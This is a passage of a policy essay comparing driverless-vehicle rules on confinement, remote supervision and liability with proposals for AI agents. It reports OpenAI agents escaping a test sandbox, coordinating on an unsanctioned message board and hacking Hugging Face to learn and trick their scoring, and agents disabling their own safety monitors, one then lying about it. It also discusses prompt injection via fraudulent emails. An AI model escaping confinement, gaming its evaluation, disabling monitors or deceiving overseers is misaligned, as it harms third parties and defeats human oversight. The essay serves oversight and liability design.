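| Counterparties | Deal with twelve named suppliers. | A list of permitted merchants and email addresses |
| Duration | Work on weekdays from 8 am to 6 pm, for 90 days. | Login credentials that expire |
| Creating other agents | None. | The server that runs the agent |

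If the office needs something that only a thirteenth supplier sells, the agent should put the request in a queue for an employee. If it tries to order anyway, the card issuer refuses the payment. The agent can still buy the wrong toner, but over three months it can waste at most £9,000. Ten copies of the agent, each with its own card, could waste £90,000, so the limit should apply to all the firm's agents combined.

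An official could check each row of this table without understanding a language model. Checking how the rows combine is harder. For example, the agent may read past orders and write to suppliers. Each permission looks harmless alone, but together they let the agent tell one supplier what another charges. With twenty tools, there are 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of any size.

### Work on agents' permissions

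Engineers have begun to build some of these controls. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth, the common standard that lets one program use a person's account at another without the password. An agent would carry credentials identifying it, the person it acts for and what that person has allowed. A hotel could then check the agent's authority, much as a police officer can check a German robotaxi's papers.

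Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, lets a customer sign a digital "mandate" stating what an agent may buy and on what terms, which the seller and the payment company can verify. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how to apply existing identity and authorisation standards to such agents.

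These measures set limits on what an agent may do, but they do not stop a stranger from misleading it within those limits. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) addresses that problem with a system called CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a fixed plan before the agent reads any outside text and tracks where each piece of data came from. A supplier's email can provide a delivery date, but it cannot add a payment to the plan. The agent completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with this protection, compared with 84% without it. That drop is modest for office purchasing, but it would probably be larger for work in which the agent has to read something before it can know what to do next.

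This work makes it more practical to have an authority that approves a whole domain, though none of it creates one. An official could require a firm to use known controls instead of assessing a new set for every application.

### One permission opens others

A car leaves its approved area only by crossing the boundary, which anyone with its position and a map can detect. An agent's permissions have no physical boundary like this. If the purchasing agent had an open web browser, it could use any website that accepts a form. It could open an email account and write to a supplier outside the list, or rent a server and start another agent there. Allowing the browser would therefore undo many of the table's limits on accounts, counterparties and creating other agents. A code shell, which lets an agent write and run its own programs, would have much the same effect unless the computer is closed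 off.

Computer scientists knew about this difficulty long before language models existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson described how hard it is to stop a program from leaking the data it works on. Blocking the obvious outputs is not enough because a program can, for instance, vary how heavily it uses a shared machine, and another program can read the variations as a signal.

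Three years later, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no method can decide, for every possible set of access rules, whether a program could eventually obtain a right it was not supposed to have. People can still verify a particular simple system. A method also exists for rules that do not allow the creation of new users, files or programs, although it may be too slow to use. The proof is a strong reason to include the last row of the table. Letting an agent create other agents makes it harder to supervise and can also make its limits impossible to check in advance.

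Having a physical body does not make an agent easy to confine if its tasks are open-ended. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) found existing policies for autonomous vehicles and industrial robots insufficient for robots that use modern AI to act in the physical world. One of their examples is a humanoid robot that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table. Restricting the robot to the kitchen would not prevent that. Driverless cars are easier to confine because they only drive, and much of the difficulty of driving depends on the place and the weather.

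### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment closed off from the internet. According to *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026), the agents escaped through a software flaw that the software's owner did not know about.

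The first accounts described a single agent, but researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later found that many had taken part. The researchers spent six days on site at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate closed environments used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test scored them so that they could trick the scoring program. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

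The agents therefore crossed both the boundary around the test and the boundaries between agents. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, relayed a Reuters report that the agent had been free for a week before OpenAI realised. An operator that tracks its driverless cars should notice within minutes if one leaves its approved area. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had already hijacked user accounts at Hugging Face and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May.

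This was an extreme case. OpenAI had instructed the agents to attack software, and most of the activity came from an unreleased internal model. An agent that orders office supplies is less skilled at breaking out, or at least has less reason to try. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI also excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, so their findings do not establish how good the isolation was. But OpenAI, a leading developer, believed it had confined these agents, and an authority that approved the same arrangement on paper would probably have believed so too.

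The incident also shows why emergency geofencing would be difficult to apply to agents. In principle, a developer could instruct thousands of agents on its own servers faster than Waymo could redirect its cars. But Hugging Face did not know whose agents were attacking it, and OpenAI identified them as its own only after an investigation. A fire officer can read the company's name on a robotaxi, whereas a website under attack would have to send its message to every large developer. Each developer would then need a way to tell a real emergency from a request by a shop that wanted to keep out price-comparison agents. The message would also not stop agents that had already escaped their developer's control. Against those, Hugging Face had to rely on its own defences, including an AI system that helped to detect the attack.

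### Is stopping safe for an agent?

Suppose the Manchester agent finds a cheaper hotel, cancels the first booking, and then reaches its spending limit before the second hotel confirms. If it stops there, forty people have no rooms. Stopping can also be unsafe for a car, as on tram tracks, but the agent's failure may go unnoticed until the guests arrive.

A partial solution is the database transaction, a group of steps that either all take effect or none do. It works well when one system controls every step, but two hotels and a bank do not share a database. Garcia-Molina and Salem's *Sagas* (1987) proposed a looser method, which pairs each step with another that compensates for it, such as a refund for a payment. Many business systems work this way. But some steps have no such remedy. The agent cannot recover a non-refundable deposit or undo a hotel's having read an email.

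The better protection is to put the steps in a safe order. The agent should obtain the second hotel's confirmation before it cancels the first, and leave anything irreversible until last. Its minimal risk condition could then be a state in which it takes on no new commitments, has completed or reversed the step in progress, and has given an employee a list of everything still open. This is fairly easy for the purchasing agent, because an unfinished paper order can usually wait until morning. It is much harder for an agent that trades shares, because an open position can keep losing money while the agent does nothing.

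An orderly stop also requires the agent to keep some of its permissions for a few more minutes. This would be unwise if a fraudster had taken control of it, and even more so if it were attacking another company. A deployer therefore needs a second procedure that cuts off the agent's access at once and leaves a person, or a simple separate program, to handle its unfinished tasks. The German rule for restarting a vehicle would suit both procedures, because someone would have to establish why the agent stopped before letting it continue.

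### Which agents can be confined?

A bounded domain can work for an agent with a fixed job, specific tools and a list of counterparties, if other systems enforce its limits and an interrupted task can wait. The purchasing agent meets these conditions, and so would many agents that book travel or reconcile invoices. An agent that has an unrestricted web browser or can create other agents does not. An authority could still define a domain for such an agent, but would have little idea what actions it had allowed.

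Agents that write software fall in between. A firm can let one run any code on a disposable computer with no network connection. Only the finished program leaves that computer, and an employee reviews it first. This is sensible for most such agents, but after July 2026 a regulator should be reluctant to rely on it alone for the models that are best at hacking.

An agent confined in this way is no longer general-purpose, even though the model inside it is. The firm could recover some of the breadth by giving the agent a new domain for each task, such as hotel websites and a travel budget on Monday and the suppliers' catalogues on Tuesday, with each set of permissions expiring when the task ends. But if the employee who assigns the task also writes the domain, no authority has approved it. An authority could instead approve templates for common jobs. An agent that moved between these templates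 could do a good deal of ordinary office work, but a request that fitted none of them would have to wait for a person.

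## Who watches when nobody drives, and can people supervise agents the same way?

An office AI agent has to wait for a person when a task falls outside its permissions. Driverless cars sometimes have to wait for a person too, so companies keep staff in control rooms or near the road. Some drive the cars remotely, some advise them, and others mainly watch.

### Driving, advising and watching

In remote driving, a person outside the vehicle steers and brakes it over a radio link. Germany regulates this separately from autonomous driving, under the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2025), an ordinance that began a five-year trial on 1 December 2025. The remote driver legally counts as the driver while controlling the vehicle, and must be at least 21, work for the vehicle's keeper, have held the right class of licence for three years and be in Germany while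 driving. In Bird & Bird's *Germany*, the lawyer Benjamin von Bodungen wonders how a remote driver is supposed to set up the warning triangle that German traffic law requires after a breakdown.

Delay is a more serious problem. The ordinance uses the term *Fahrtverzug* for the distance a vehicle covers without control because of signal delay. At the ordinance's top speed of 80 kilometres an hour, or about 22 metres a second, a vehicle travels nearly 7 metres during a 0.3-second delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven American companies, cites research suggesting that a delay this long can make remote driving dangerous.

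In remote assistance, the vehicle keeps driving itself while a person supplies information or advice. At an unusual road closure, an assistant might tell the car which detour is open. Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, anyone who steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time is a remote driver. Aurora told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its assistants cannot drive its lorries, but Tesla said its staff can take control of a car at up to 10 miles an hour, which looks like remote driving by California's definition. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), some Waymo staff could prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 miles an hour, but they had done so only in training.

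Japan's operation supervisors mostly monitor, which means they watch over the service and act when something goes wrong. According to Ikeuchi's *Initiatives for Realization of Automated Driving by Japan Police*, the operator must place a supervisor either in the vehicle or at a station with remote monitoring equipment. After an accident, the supervisor must immediately alert the nearest fire department and send a staff member to the scene to do what can't be done from a control room, such as putting out a warning triangle.

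### Who may do the job

Germany's technical supervisor combines monitoring with limited assistance. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks a lane in Munich, and a robotaxi can pass it only by crossing a solid line. Under the passage of the Road Traffic Act that Fischer (2025) quotes, the vehicle must first bring itself to a minimal risk condition and then propose manoeuvres for continuing the journey. The supervisor can approve one of these manoeuvres or deactivate the driving system.

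The ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr requires the supervisor to have a degree or a state technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. The supervisor must also complete the manufacturer's training, hold a driving licence for that class of vehicle and have no more than three penalty points. Bitkom, an industry association, objected in its *Stellungnahme Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung (AFGBV) des BMDV* (2022) to requiring technical degrees for staff who help monitor large fleets, arguing that this would make hiring harder without improving safety.

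The ordinance now lets the supervisor use helpers who have three years' experience in transport or the motor trade instead of a degree. The manufacturer must retrain these helpers at least once a year, ending with a practical test that includes simulated malfunctions. This seems a sensible compromise, because deciding whether a car may pass a lorry takes more knowledge of traffic than of engineering, and someone who has just practised handling a malfunction is more useful when one happens than a graduate who hasn't.

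California is stricter about remote drivers than about remote assistants. A remote driver must have a permit from the DMV, no more than one violation point and no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years. A remote assistant needs a valid driving licence, and the company must train and certify them for each type of request. The rule does not specify which country must issue the licence. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold local licences. Markey's office criticises this because road rules differ between countries.

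Under Britain's main scheme, this duty will fall on the licensed no-user-in-charge operator, whichever member of its staff is on shift.

### How many vehicles can one person look after?

Eiheiji planned to have one supervisor watch three seven-seat carts in its first Level 4 service, according to Jiji Press' *自動運転「レベル4」解禁 自家用車は対象外* (2023). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43. These figures describe different work, because the Japanese supervisor watches the carts while Waymo's assistants answer requests from its cars.

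Neither Germany's rules for technical supervisors nor California's for remote assistants set a maximum number of vehicles per person. California requires each company to explain how it decides how many assistants it needs. This is better than a fixed ratio, because the workload depends on how often the vehicles need help. If N vehicles each send r requests an hour, and each request takes t hours to answer, one assistant is busy for a fraction N × r × t of the time. With 43 cars, one request per car per hour and one minute per request, the assistant is busy 43/60 of the time, or 72%. With two requests per car per hour, the assistant would have 86 minutes of work every hour, and cars would queue for help.

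All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff intervene. Without that number, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether one assistant for 43 cars is enough. Even an average would be insufficient, because a flood or a power cut can leave hundreds of cars needing help at once.

Since July 2026, California has required makers of driverless cars to certify that staff who can see what the vehicle is doing will answer an emergency official within 30 seconds, whether the official calls or uses the car's voice link. The staff must be able to immobilise the car or have it moved as the official directs.

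### Safety first, advice afterwards

These regimes all expect a driverless vehicle to reach safety without waiting for a person. The person then decides exceptional cases, such as whether to cross a solid line. Waymo (2026) reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds between its cars and its American centres, and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. A 250-millisecond delay could be dangerous for a remote driver in fast traffic, but a car that has already stopped can wait 15 seconds. One person can therefore look after many cars, whereas a Level 3 fleet would need one person for each car.

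This arrangement protects people better against a late answer than against a wrong one. Waymo's system can reject an assistant's advice, and the other companies gave similar assurances. But Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was out, after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The car had cameras and the assistant had the authority to answer, and each may have made the other's mistake more likely, because a system that asks for advice has some reason to rely on the reply.

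### Asking a person to approve every step

Many AI agents instead ask permission before each significant action. The Manchester agent might ask before it sends an email, pays a deposit or accepts the menu. This may be safer than the robotaxi arrangement because a person must consent to each of these actions, but only if somebody reads every request properly, even after hundreds of them.

Anthropic, an AI developer, reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness, but a person who has approved a long run of harmless requests is badly prepared to notice a harmful one. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced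 users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that they had moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent, a shift much like the one in the vehicle regimes but made without a licence.

Having a person approve every action would be impractical anyway, because agents are fast and numerous. If a firm runs ten agents that each act every five seconds, they take 7,200 actions an hour. A reviewer who spends twenty seconds on each action can check 180 an hour, so the firm would need forty reviewers, and it would be cheaper to have them do the work themselves.

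Firm limits on an agent can remove many requests for approval. Anthropic reported in 2025 that confining its coding agent to approved files and network connections cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. If the Manchester agent has a card with a spending limit and can write only to listed hotels, nobody needs to approve each enquiry about room rates, and the person can give proper attention to a non-refundable deposit.

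### Can a supervisor see what an agent is doing?

A remote assistant sees the street through the car's cameras and usually recognises the problem within seconds. An agent's supervisor may get a long log of messages and program commands, in which the step that matters may look ordinary. For example, "Cancel reservation" is a routine command, but it is a serious mistake if the replacement hotel has not confirmed.

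An agent's explanation of its reasons may leave out the important one. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. Newer models may do better or worse, but a supervisor should not have to rely on the agent's own account. The bank's list of payments and the hotel's confirmation are better evidence because the agent did not write them.

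A second AI system can read logs much faster than a person and pass doubtful cases to a human reviewer. OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use this way. Anthropic has an AI classifier that blocks risky actions so that users don't have to approve each one, but in the company's tests it missed 17% of a set of real actions that went beyond what the user had asked. That miss rate is tolerable if the classifier is an extra layer of protection on top of a payment limit, but it would be alarming if the classifier were the only protection.

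A monitor also has to stay switched on. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that two agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding work. One of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents starting software with the monitoring off. It had not established whether the two agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring. The cause matters to the engineers who have to correct it, but either way the supervisor is left with an unwatched agent and a log that may show no problem.

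### What could carry over

Germany's rule on losing contact is a good answer to that problem. A state authority must revoke an area approval once it learns that there is no longer an assured way to deactivate the vehicles or release manoeuvres. An agent's permission could lapse the same way, but automatically. Its login credentials might expire every few minutes unless a separate monitoring program renewed them. An agent that switched off its monitor would soon lose access to the hotel accounts and the payment card. This works only if the agent cannot change the monitor or renew the credentials itself. An authority could have an outside tester check that.

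An agent with a settled job and its supervisor can also divide work the way a driverless vehicle and its supervisor do. When the chosen hotel demands a non-refundable deposit, the Manchester agent could pause, keep the existing booking intact, and ask the employee whether to pay, try another hotel, or ask for better terms. The employee would see the hotel's message and the cancellation terms alongside these options. Systems separate from the agent should trigger some of these pauses, for instance when a payment exceeds a limit, because an agent misled by a fraudulent email may not recognise that anything is exceptional.

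California's approach of certifying people for each type of request they handle suits agent supervisors better than Germany's requirement of an engineering degree. An experienced event organiser can judge a hotel's cancellation terms without knowing how a language model works, but would be a poor supervisor for an agent that changes payroll software. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it specifies no qualification or response time.

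An authority could also test the supervisors. Airport security companies insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage to see whether screeners notice them. A deployer could likewise insert bad requests among real ones and record how many the supervisor refuses. This would be a far better check on approval fatigue than limiting each person to ten agents, because ten booking agents might produce two questions a day while one coding agent produces hundreds.

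The 30-second telephone line would help a hotel or bank whose systems an agent was disrupting, provided the agent identified its deployer. A small firm could not staff such a line at night, but it could pay the agent's developer or a specialist company to answer, much as a British taxi firm might leave oversight to a licensed operator. Whoever answered would have to be able to stop the agent at once.

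Human supervision is still not sufficient for an agent with open-ended tasks and broad access. A robotaxi's supervisor can rely on the car to stop and stay where it is. Thousands of fast agents could do a great deal of damage before anyone read the first alert, so an authority should count a supervisor as protection only where other systems keep the agent paused until the supervisor decides.

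## Who pays and who is punished when a driverless vehicle causes harm, and who would answer for an agent?

Suppose a robotaxi with nobody aboard turns across a cycle lane and hits a cyclist, who breaks her leg and cannot work for three months. Somebody has to pay for her treatment, lost wages and bicycle. Somebody may also have committed a crime, and a regulator may penalise the company even if nobody has. After an ordinary crash, a careless driver and the driver's insurer usually bear these consequences. When there is no driver, different people may have to pay, stand trial and answer to the regulator.

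### Germany

In Germany the cyclist could claim directly from the motor insurer of the keeper, the company running the robotaxi. The keeper is strictly liable, so it must pay for harm its vehicle causes even if it did nothing wrong. The only exception is force majeure, such as a natural disaster. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain that a fault in the automation does not normally count as force majeure, because it is one of the risks of running the vehicle. The cyclist therefore does not have to find out whether a sensor, a map or a person was to blame. She would probably receive less if she had ridden through a red light.

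Since 2017, Germany's limits on strict liability have been twice as high for automated driving as for ordinary cars. CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* puts the higher limits at €10 million for personal injury and €2 million for property damage. A crash involving a full bus might reach these limits, but a single broken leg would not. A victim who can prove negligence may recover more.

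The cyclist could also sue the technical supervisor for carelessly neglecting the duty to monitor the vehicle. German law presumes that an ordinary driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise, but it does not presume this of a technical supervisor, so the cyclist would have to prove the carelessness. The keeper's insurance must cover the supervisor too.

The insurer would probably then try to recover its money from the manufacturer. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste say that such claims are slow and often fail, because insurers have limited access to the vehicle's data and struggle to prove a particular software fault. The cyclist is well protected, but the keeper's insurer may be left paying for bad software, which would give the manufacturer less reason to improve it.

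German criminal law punishes individuals, not companies. A prosecutor could charge a supervisor who carelessly approved the turn, or an engineer who released the software knowing it failed to detect cyclists. CMS notes that criminal liability for defective products is well established in Germany, but that nobody has yet clarified how it applies to autonomous driving. If every engineer took reasonable care and the software still failed, there may be nobody to convict.

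### Japan

Japan's Act on Securing Compensation for Automobile Accidents makes anyone who operates a vehicle for their own benefit liable for injuries it causes. Operators can avoid paying only by proving that they took due care, that the victim or a third party was at fault, and that the vehicle had no defect. Lawyers call this near-strict liability because operators rarely prove all three. The last would be especially hard for a driverless service, which would have to show that its software worked properly in the seconds before the crash.

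City-Yuwa Partners' *Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's survey of the Japanese rules, confirms that the Act also makes insurance compulsory. This insurance pays up to ¥1.2 million for an ordinary injury and ¥30 million for a death. Three months' lost wages and hospital treatment could easily exceed the injury limit, so the cyclist would claim the rest from the operator or its voluntary insurance. The Act does not cover her bicycle, so she would have to prove negligence to be compensated for it, or a defect if she sued the manufacturer.

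Prosecution is harder because, as City-Yuwa Partners explain, Japanese law excludes specified automated operation from its definition of "driving", so the offences for careless drivers do not easily apply. A prosecutor would more likely use the general offence of professional negligence, which could apply to a supervisor or an engineer but again requires proof that an individual was careless.

In March 2026 the research association IATSS tried to fill some of these gaps with its *Guidelines for the Disciplined Deployment of Level 4 Automated Driving Vehicles* (2026), which cover civil, administrative and criminal responsibility. They came from a project led by Takeyoshi Imai, a law professor and practising lawyer. The project responded to a concern that uncertainty about liability could hold back a useful technology. The guidelines do not bind any court, but a judge with no precedent to follow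 might well consult them.

### The United States

American tort law, which governs compensation for wrongs, varies by state, but the cyclist would usually have to sue the robotaxi company or settle with it. In most states she could not sue the insurer directly. She would need evidence that the company was negligent or its vehicle defective. A company like Waymo both develops and operates its vehicles, so it would at least be clear whom to sue.

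States require some proof that a company can pay. California asks makers of driverless cars for $5 million in insurance, a bond or evidence that they can cover claims themselves. An ordinary Californian driver needs only $30,000 of cover for injury to one person.

American juries can also award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, over a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system. The threat of such a verdict probably motivates a manufacturer more than a German insurer's claim for a broken leg. But it does little for the victims whom the German rule protects best, those whose injuries are too small to justify hiring software experts.

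Two American cases suggest that prosecutors find it easier to charge a safety driver than to charge a company for the harm its car causes. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. When a car has nobody aboard, there is no safety driver to charge. American law does allow the prosecution of companies. Cruise, whose robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023, agreed the following year to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, but the charge was for giving federal investigators a false report, not for the injury.

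### Great Britain

Britain has the simplest rule on who pays first. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, an injured cyclist would have to show only that an insured automated vehicle at least partly caused the accident while driving itself. The insurer must then compensate her. The Act covers death, injury and most property damage, but not damage to the vehicle. It limits the insurer's liability for property damage but not for injury.

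According to HSF Kramer's *green light for new automated and electric vehicles act* (2018), the insurer can then recover its money from anyone liable under existing law, such as the manufacturer. The cyclist's own carelessness could reduce her payment.

However, this rule may not yet apply in Britain. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* covers only vehicles on a list that the transport secretary must publish. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) reported in February that the government had never published one. If a robotaxi injured the cyclist before its model was listed, she would have to prove negligence, as in the United States, though the company would still need ordinary motor insurance.

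The criminal rules are in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, most of which is not yet in force. A robotaxi passenger is not responsible for the driving. The Act's immunity covers the user-in-charge, such as a person in a privately owned car who can take over when asked. If that car hits a cyclist while driving itself, the user-in-charge cannot be guilty of careless or dangerous driving.

The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) set out the limits of this immunity. It ends when the time for responding to a request to take over runs out. It does not cover bad parking after the user leaves the car, unpaid tolls, or tampering that lets the car drive itself where it should not. It does cover a user who has taken back control if even a careful and competent driver could not have avoided the offence in the time left.

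If a driverless car in Britain does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the company behind it faces regulatory sanctions rather than criminal liability. Interface writes that British law makes the manufacturer or software developer directly liable for driving offences, but the Department for Transport describes a system in which the regulator can fine the company, called the authorised self-driving entity. The regulator can also order the company to compensate road users for loss, damage or annoyance.

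The Act's criminal offences for companies mainly concern honesty. An authorised self-driving entity or a licensed operator commits an offence if it gives the government false safety information or withholds safety information it had to supply. The offence is more serious if the missing information would have revealed a higher risk of a particular kind of accident and such an accident then kills or seriously injures someone. The manager responsible for supplying the information is also guilty unless they can prove due diligence. A senior manager who agreed to the deception is guilty too. If the robotaxi company had hidden tests in which its cars overlooked cyclists, a prosecutor could use these offences without explaining how the software worked.

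### What changes on 9 December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive should make it easier to claim compensation from the companies that write the software. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) dates the German parliament's vote to 8 October. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) calls the reform the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989.

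Product liability was already strict, meaning a victim had to prove a defect but not carelessness. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether software was a product. The Directive settles this by covering software in any form, including cloud services and AI systems. It also takes account of the control manufacturers keep after a sale, so a car that was safe when it left the factory may become defective because of a bad update or because its maker failed to supply a necessary one.

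Courts will be able to order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses. They may also presume one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. An insurer that has paid the cyclist takes over her rights, so it should benefit from the same rules. This could ease German insurers' difficulty in recovering money from manufacturers. Nicolas expects that the first court decisions will have to establish when a software fault justifies compensation.

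The rules will start at different times in different countries. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian entrepreneur who builds his own software, reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. In every country the Directive applies only to products that enter the market after 9 December, so for some years the cyclist's rights may depend on when the software driving the vehicle that hit her entered the market.

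The same Directive covers AI agents. A company that substantially modifies someone else's agent can become liable as its manufacturer, which partly settles who is responsible when one company builds a model and another adapts it for business travel. If the original developer is outside the EU, the victim may be able to claim from an importer or, in some cases, an online platform.

But the Directive compensates individuals only for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial loss. If a firm in Munich had an agent like the Manchester one, and the agent took a family's provisional hotel reservation, the family might pay €400 more for another hotel and would have no claim under the Directive. Nor would a hotel whose booking system crashed under the agent's requests, because the hotel is a business. If the agent deleted the family's holiday photographs,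 the family could claim the cost of restoring them. Most of the harm an office agent is likely to cause therefore falls outside the new law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

### Should liability follow control?

Interface's April 2025 policy brief argues more generally that responsibility should lie with whoever can control what an agent does. As agents become more autonomous, users have less control, so developers should bear more of the liability.

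At Levels 1 and 2 of the brief's five-level scale, an agent performs narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user remains mainly liable. At Level 5, the agent decides for itself when and how to act, with open access to other systems, and developers bear much more of the liability. The brief's summary says that responsibility begins to shift at Level 3, but its main text groups Level 3 with the lower levels, where the user is in charge.

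For most agents, the brief proposes that courts ask whether each party took reasonable care, given what that party could control. It suggests strict liability might suit Level 5 agents, because they could be dangerous even when everyone is careful. A Level 4 agent might avoid strict liability if it had good safeguards, such as access to only a limited set of websites and human approval of payments. Developers would then have a financial reason to build those safeguards.

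This aim is sensible, but it could reward developers for adding an approval button that makes the user appear to be in control, even if users approve nearly every request. The British rule on taking over a car is a useful model. A user should be responsible for approving an agent's action only if a careful person could have recognised the problem in the time available from what the agent displayed.

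The brief acknowledges other weaknesses in its comparison with vehicles, including how little evidence there is yet of how well the British law works. Britain will also authorise vehicles before they drive themselves, whereas no authority approves agents, so users must take more care in choosing one. If users could escape liability by giving up control, they might deploy the most autonomous agents carelessly. Interface therefore wants both users and developers to bear some liability.

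Vehicle law does not base the duty to compensate on control. In Germany the vehicle's keeper pays although it did not write the software, and in Britain the insurer pays although it controls nothing. The law chooses them because an injured person can find them and they have money. Control matters later, when the insurer seeks reimbursement or a prosecutor looks for someone to charge. British law also uses a single test of whether a vehicle can drive itself, rather than a scale of five levels, so everyone can know in advance which rules apply.

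### Four parties and a false invoice

Suppose the Manchester firm gives its booking agent access to email and the company's bank account. An employee tells the agent to secure forty rooms by Friday. A swindler posing as the hotel then sends new bank details, and the agent pays the swindler a £6,000 deposit. The hotel has held the rooms and turned away other guests, but has received nothing.

The swindler is most to blame and will probably never be found. The developer could have prevented the loss by designing the agent so that an email cannot change where it sends money, the firm by limiting payments to approved accounts, and the employee by calling the hotel.

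Knowing the agent's level of autonomy does not settle how to divide the £6,000. The agent might be at Level 4 when it chooses hotels but at Level 2 when it makes payments, if the firm had set it to ask before paying. The firm might also have given a cautious agent far too much access. A court would have to examine the model, the firm's settings, the employee's instructions and the email, which would soon cost more than the hotel lost.

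The German approach would handle this dispute better. The deployer would pay the hotel first, so the hotel could recover its money without learning anything about language models. The deployer could then claim from the developer if the agent was defective. Like a vehicle's keeper, the deployer chose to run the agent for its own purposes, and it decided what the agent could access. The hotel also thought it was dealing with the deployer.

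Existing law sometimes produces a similar result. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the passenger had to show that the airline had not taken reasonable care. Under a strict rule, the hotel would not have to prove a lack of care.

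But deployers are not always companies. The 2021 bill before the German Bundestag assumed that private citizens would not be keepers of driverless vehicles for the foreseeable future. That assumption would be wrong for agents, because a student can run one from a laptop. Strict liability would do little for the hotel if the deployer had no money. For cars, compulsory insurance addresses this problem.

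### Could compulsory insurance cover agents?

Interface proposes that insurers promptly compensate people harmed by AI agents and then recover the money from whoever was responsible, as they do for automated vehicles. The obstacles are that the harm is often purely financial, many agents can fail at the same time, and victims may not know which agent harmed them.

Motor insurance mostly covers injured people and damaged property, which limits the number of claims. When a stopped robotaxi blocks a street, the drivers behind it cannot normally claim for missed appointments. An agent that disabled a booking platform for a day could cause small losses to thousands of hotels, their guests and their suppliers. If all of them could claim, no insurer could estimate the total. A compulsory policy would have to list the losses it covered, such as mistaken payments and repairs to damaged systems. Britain's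 redress orders are a better model for small losses spread among many people, because a regulator can arrange compensation without thousands of lawsuits.

The second problem is more serious. Suppose that an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance every year of losing £10,000 because of its agent. The insurer expects to pay 10,000 × 0.01 × £10,000 = £1 million a year. If the losses are independent of one another, the standard deviation of the total is

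£10,000 × √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ £99,500

so the insurer will almost never have to pay more than about £1.3 million. But suppose that every firm uses the same model, and that once in a hundred years a swindler finds an email that deceives all of the agents. The insurer's average annual cost is still £1 million, but in the bad year it must find £100 million at once.

Robotaxis, like agents, share software, but a fault causes a crash only when a car encounters a situation that triggers it, and the company can take the fleet off the road after the first few accidents. A swindler could exploit a fault in many firms' agents almost at once by sending the same email to 10,000 firms in a minute. Insurers and governments have dealt with comparable risks before. American nuclear operators share the cost of a major accident under a 1957 law that also caps their total liability, and British insurers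 have a state-backed pool for terrorism. A compulsory scheme for agents would probably need a similar arrangement, with a limit on the total payable for a single fault.

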